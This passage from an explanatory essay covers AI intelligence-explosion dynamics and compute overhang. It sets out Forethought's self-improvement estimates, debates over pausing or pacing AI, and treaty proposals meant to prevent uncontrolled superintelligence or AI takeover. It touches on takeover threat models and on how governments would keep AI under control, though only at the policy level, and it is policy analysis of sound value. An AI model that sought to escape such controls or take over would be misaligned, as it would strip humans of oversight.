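Forethought illustrates the process with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, after which the same hardware runs two researchers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress fizzles out. If each needs only one and a half times as many, they take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and the whole infinite series adds up to eight months. In general, let *r* be the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each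 doubling then takes

$$2^{\frac{1}{r}-1}$$

times as long as the last, so progress accelerates if *r* is above 1.

Starting with a thousand researchers instead of one shortens every doubling but leaves *r* unchanged. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same conclusion with a different model, in which more compute can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. He adds that an improvement contributes to further gains only once developers have built it into the next AI. If a development cycle takes three months and each gain leads to one twice as large in the next cycle, gains can double no faster than every three months, however many machines there are.

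In August 2025 Forethought estimated how large the explosion could be. It assumed that full automation would replace each human researcher with 30 AI systems thinking 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in research effort. Its median guess was that software progress would at first be only eight times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.3 in the formula for research teams. Its median for *r* was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Its simulations gave about a 60 percent chance of more than three years' worth of AI progress in under a year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten years' worth. Forethought held compute fixed throughout and had little confidence in the exact figures.

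The main dispute is over experiments, which need the same chips as the AI researchers. A training cluster running 1.2 million copies has no computing power left for experiments. In the formula given earlier, a ρ of −0.2 limits the speed-up from unlimited AI researchers to about 30-fold. Epoch AI pointed to an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which Forethought calculates would limit the speed-up to about six-fold.

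Forethought gave several reasons for expecting a weaker bottleneck in AI research. Studies of manufacturing usually observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by about a factor of two, whereas automation would change it by many orders of magnitude. These studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. Better algorithms also mean that experiments need less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. The number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs that the world can run has fallen for ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This counts against the objection that only experiments of that size are informative.

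That last point counts against a strict bottleneck but does not exclude a moderate one, since the number of researchers grew over the same years and could have made up part of the loss. Forethought estimated that ρ was most likely between −0.2 and 0. It gave a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone would bring a gain equivalent to 100,000 times as much training compute within a year.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data on compute and wages at leading AI developers to estimate how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. They replace each other readily in its baseline model, but hardly at all in a version that allows for the growing cost of experiments at the largest scale. Taken literally, the second result means that adding researchers without adding compute would not speed up progress. Which result is right depends on whether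 small experiments can substitute for large ones.

### A new method on old chips

All of these estimates assume that human-level AI will resemble today's language models. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2025 that language models will never reach human level, and that a method closer to the way the brain learns will do so with far less compute. He guessed that roughly one gaming GPU would be enough to train a human-level AI and run it at human speed.

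The chips that companies bought for language models would then form the kind of overhang that Shulman and Sandberg described. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from 2025, projected that the world would have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027, enough to run 100 million human-level AIs at one per chip. Byrnes thought the new method would take at most two years, and perhaps 30 person-years of research or fewer, to go from seeming irrelevant to far surpassing people.

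Byrnes argued that at least one powerful learning method remains undiscovered, despite the money to be made from finding it. His main evidence was the human brain, which learns science and engineering with a design simple enough to fit in the genome, though nobody yet knows how it works. He conceded that such oversights are rare, but listed a few, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. He also noted that mathematicians can spend decades on a problem whose solution looks elegant in hindsight.

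The brain shows that such a method exists, but it is much weaker evidence that the method would run on one GPU. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, and at one byte each they would fill the memory of about 1,250 H100s. If every AI learned separately and so could not share its parameters with the others, the forecast stock of chips would hold about 80,000 AIs, not 100 million. A method very different from today's might also run badly on chips designed for today's methods. The suitcase comparison is limited too, because nobody was spending billions of dollars a year to improve suitcases, as companies are to improve AI.

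Byrnes also expected language models to remain useful research tools, like software libraries and search engines, and not to find the new method themselves. That prediction looks less likely to hold after the Navier–Stokes proof. If AI agents do discover the method, AI research will already be moving quickly when it arrives, and the change will be less surprising. Byrnes anticipated this point and was not sure it mattered, because he was concerned with what follows the discovery. He is right about hardware, since the same chips would be available to run a method that needs a thousandth of the compute, whoever found it.

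## Whether slowing AI builds up an overhang

Sandberg drew policy advice from the argument as early as 2010. In *Why early singularities are softer*, he warned that a sudden late breakthrough would come when most societies were unprepared and would leave little time to make the AI docile. Being first would bring large advantages, so developers would have an incentive to compromise on safety.

The danger comes from the gap between hardware and software, so Sandberg considered reducing it by getting the software earlier or the hardware later. He presumed that removing the software obstacles early would be very hard, because somebody would already have done it if it were easy. Another option was to speed up brain emulation, which might also supply the insights AI was missing. He thought this would be relatively good, because AI would then arrive early, when hardware was still limited.

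On the hardware side, he raised the possibility of deliberately slowing Moore's law. He listed this with ways to limit arms races and the spread of the technology, as institutions that might prepare the world for an unexpected breakthrough. "Who would want to slow down Moore's law?" he asked. He expected all of these institutions to be very hard to set up because most groups, almost by definition, would not see the breakthrough coming, and few people would maintain expensive protections against something that seemed unlikely.

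Sandberg did not suggest slowing software, which by his reasoning would make things worse because hardware would keep accumulating in the meantime. Other people later used the same reasoning to argue against pausing AI development, and the word "overhang" took on new meanings in the process.

### What "overhang" came to mean

In 2010, Shulman and Sandberg used "overhang" to mean spare hardware for running a finished AI. Stein-Perlman (2023) reports in *Taboo “compute overhang”* that researchers were by then using several definitions. When he asked friends what the term meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought this concept was useless, because with arbitrarily good methods people could train human-level AI on very little hardware. Shulman and Sandberg's definition avoids that problem because it concerns the hardware for one particular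 program, the first that works.

Stein-Perlman proposed, as a standard definition of overhang, the extent to which "the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up". This definition concerns hardware for making better AI, and it can apply long before anyone has built human-level AI. A reply to the post distinguished two further meanings, using AGI (artificial general intelligence) for roughly what others call human-level AI.

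| Meaning | When there is an overhang |
|---|---|
| Original | Existing computers could run many copies of the first human-level AI, or run it much faster |
| In debates about pauses | Developers could quickly make their largest training runs much larger |
| Pre-AGI | Researchers could find an algorithm good enough for AGI before training runs reach the largest size attainable at short notice |
| Post-AGI | With AI help, researchers could soon get much more intelligence from the compute that trained the first AGI |

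There can be an overhang in one sense but not in another. A reader of *Cruxes for overhang*, an essay by the research group AI Impacts, estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 GPUs and could run it on about 8. On those figures, the training machines could run 1,250 copies of the model, which is an overhang in the original sense. But if a developer has already trained on every chip it can get, it cannot quickly train on more, so there is no overhang in the sense used in discussions of pauses.

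Suppose instead that a law limits training to a hundredth of the available chips, and that the AI developers train under this limit has to reason for so long that one useful copy needs all the chips. As soon as the law lapsed, developers could make their training runs a hundred times larger, but they would have no spare chips to run extra copies. AI Impacts replied to the reader that people now seldom use "overhang" to mean that running a model takes little compute.

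### The argument against a pause

In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the idea of a compute overhang to argue that reaching AGI early would be safer. He wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, and that he expected short timelines to make "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang" more likely. The LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman* quotes the latter sentence in full.

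Readers there disagreed about what Altman meant. One objected that if AGI came very soon, training runs would still be far below their maximum size, so the overhang would be large. Another took him to mean that after a ten-year delay, computers would be so much better that AGI could run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The two were using different definitions of overhang, since an early AGI could leave plenty of room for larger training runs and still be expensive to copy.

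Altman's essay also suggested that leading developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used for new models. His later plans to finance chip production are harder to reconcile with the overhang argument, since more chips mean a larger overhang. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* makes this criticism, and a later comment on it puts OpenAI's 2025 compute deals at up to $1.5 trillion. The inconsistency is a reason to doubt Altman's motives, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

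AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* sets out a fuller version of the argument before criticising it. In its example, governments ban all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lift the ban completely. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can immediately train with far more compute than before, and capabilities rise very rapidly until they return to their old trend. Safety researchers and everyone else then have less time with each new generation of AI.

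Training compute has grown fivefold a year in recent years. If the compute available to developers grew at that rate through a two-year pause, their first training run afterwards could be 25 times as large as their last one before it. After a five-year pause, it could be about 3,000 times as large.

### Whether the chips would keep coming

Those figures assume that chip production would continue unchanged. AI Impacts doubted this, because AI developers are among the main buyers of GPUs and the only buyers of TPUs, a more specialised type of AI chip. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts OpenAI's stock of compute at over $15 billion, growing about 2.2-fold a year. Companies expanding in this way look at the returns on each investment before deciding whether to invest more, so a ban that removed the returns would also remove much of the reason to buy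 chips.

A comment published by AI Impacts gives the opposing view. Most technologies advance through research on the technology itself, but the bottleneck for AI may be compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not developers pause. Both points can be true, because total compute could still grow even if chips improved more slowly and companies bought fewer of them. The outcome depends on the kind of pause. If companies had to stop training new models but could still sell access to existing ones, they would probably keep buying chips to serve their customers.

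Governments could also restrict the chips themselves, as Sandberg suggested without much hope. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute* proposes the most drastic version, which is to get rid of advanced AI chips altogether. That would eliminate spare hardware for both training and running copies, but would also end many present uses of AI.

### Whether AI would catch up

According to AI Impacts, even if chips accumulate during a pause, the pause causes rapid progress later only if two further conditions hold. First, the restriction must end suddenly or developers must find a way around it. Second, AI must then be able to return to roughly the level it would have reached without the pause.

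A restriction could end suddenly if a law expired, a court struck it down or a government became alarmed by a rival's progress. But governments seldom remove restrictions completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences imposed a temporary ban on experiments with recombinant DNA. Strict guidelines replaced it after a conference at Asilomar the following year, and AI Impacts notes that the rules are still stricter than they were before the ban. This tendency is less reassuring for an international agreement, which one country could abandon or secretly violate without a formal repeal.

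AI Impacts described two extremes for how developers might catch up after a pause. In one, they return at once to the path they would have followed without it. In the other, they resume at the old rate, so a two-year pause sets them back two years. The outcome would probably fall between these, because compute is only part of what developers would have gained without a pause. A training run of 10^28 operations would go better for a company that had done one of 10^27 the year before. New models also bring in revenue, attract researchers, generate data and speed up research, and a pause would interrupt all of this. Developers could use the chips they already had, but expanding further would take time. Epoch AI estimates that each additional tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between starting a project and releasing the product.

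Better methods could make the jump larger. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) used an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would match the leader in a little over two years, and a project with a hundredth would do so in about four and a half. Two years of such progress would have the same effect as multiplying compute by eight. If the first training run after a pause also used 25 times as much actual compute, it would be equivalent to a run 200 times as large as the last one before it. This is close to a worst case, since Carlsmith expected research on methods to slow if a pause left it with fewer people and less compute.

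Even if AI progress caught up completely after a pause, dangerous AI would not arrive sooner than it would have without the pause. If developers would have reached some level of capability in the third year of a five-year pause, they would instead reach it after the fifth year at the earliest. But catching up would shorten the time between levels, so systems that would have appeared a year apart might appear within months of each other. AI Impacts considered time most valuable shortly before AI becomes very dangerous, when researchers have powerful models to study and people can see more clearly what they face. Someone who expects most safety progress to come from studying such models therefore has a strong reason to fear a rapid catch-up.

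Someone who expects alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) to take decades has much less reason to race ahead to avoid a hardware overhang. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls racing ahead "suicidal" because a solution to alignment is too far away. On that view, there is very little to gain from gradually approaching an AI that nobody can control.

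### Looking for precedents

AI Impacts examined several hundred graphs, from a database of 135 technologies and its own 21 case studies, to see whether other technologies catch up after a pause. It looked for cases in which an outside event stopped progress while an important input kept improving, and progress afterwards was unusually fast.

The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, because the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and substantial progress resumed only in 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for military aircraft, and once private buyers could get them, jet-powered cars raised the record very rapidly for two years. The record still did not quite return to its earlier trend before stalling again. Optical cable capacity, when graphed, looked more like the predicted pattern, but the delay had a technical cause,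 since the next generation of cables needed three changes to work at the same time. Another possible case, from the LessWrong discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, was the US Navy between the world wars, but the navies of the other great powers did not follow the same pattern.

AI Impacts concluded that after a pause, AI would more likely progress at a similar or slower rate than before. The search supports this less strongly than the number of graphs suggests. Few technologies have gone through a pause imposed from outside while their main input kept improving, so few could have shown an overhang. Land speed did meet those conditions, and progress was faster after the pause. The study is a good reason not to assume that AI would catch up, but it gives little evidence about how probable or how large a jump would be.

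### Accumulated compute in the pacing proposals

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, reports that by late 2026 Altman was among the technology leaders calling for developers to "pace" frontier AI. Pacing means deliberately researching the most advanced AI more slowly than possible while continuing to sell AI services. Most of the proposals leave the chips in place.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies move compute from capabilities research to serving customers and to safety work, with independent auditors checking the figures. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research and 19 percent for customers. They estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this delay is most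 likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up a stronger, more durable system.

If the cap lapsed, the company in their example could raise the share of its compute used for capabilities research from 15 to 64 percent overnight, a 4.3-fold increase. Its total stock of chips might also have grown during the year. If the stock had grown as fast as it would have without the cap, the company would have as much compute as if there had been no cap, but it would still lack the results of a year's larger experiments. The company could have kept buying chips because it would still have been earning money from customers, so one of the main replies to the pause argument is weaker here.

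Parrack regards the chips as a safeguard because the United States, with about nine times as much AI compute as China, could slow down and then speed up its research again if China began to catch up. But Parrack estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese rival does research only about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, lifting Larsen and Dean's cap would roughly double it.

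A government could avoid much of the jump by loosening the limit in stages. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes a complete pause, with all compute going to running existing models, only as a stopgap. After that, companies would have to devote, for example, at least 70 percent of their compute to outside customers and 25 percent to safety work that they publish. The government would adjust these minimums as it measured AI capabilities. Carlsmith lists overhangs among the ways restraint could do harm, but thinks it misleading to picture a single pause after which "the dam breaks" and the race resumes unchanged. He prefers restrictions that continue to apply at each new level of capability, with a way to approve the next step once it is safe enough.

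An international agreement would have to deal with accumulated chips for longer. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed banning training runs above 10^24 operations, about a five-hundredth of the compute used for Grok 4. To preserve the benefits of current AI, they would let owners keep their chips and go on running existing models, with inspectors monitoring how the chips were used. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that a country that broke the agreement might then build superintelligence quickly, whereas if governments had dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

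They would also restrict research on better methods, because they cite a trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, in less than six years a permitted training run would be enough to match Grok 4.

Under another proposal, the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, the United States and China would agree to pause software progress from about 2030 but keep adding compute. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed, an explosion that would otherwise have taken a year might take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Under Parrack's square-root rule, it would take about five weeks in 2033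 and just under four days in 2040. Serial bottlenecks of the kind Sandberg described would probably lengthen all these times, but even the slower figures would leave governments little time to react.

To defend against this, *Plan A* would have each country put nearly all its data centres where the other country could destroy them if the first broke the deal. Forethought doubts that this would work, because detecting a violation might take days and the country that responded would probably lose its own data centres as well. It also notes that the extra danger depends on how bad things would be without the plan. If an intelligence explosion were almost certain to cause human extinction anyway, making it faster would add little risk. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, *Plan A* could create a new danger.

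Forethought leans towards the opposite plan, in which countries stop adding chips and let software improve slowly. This plan also has drawbacks, because new methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and a large model that reasons in readable text may be safer than a smaller one that does not. Forethought favours starting this way mainly because it is easier to reverse. Countries can add chips later if software proves too dangerous, but they will be very reluctant to destroy data centres and factories they have already built.
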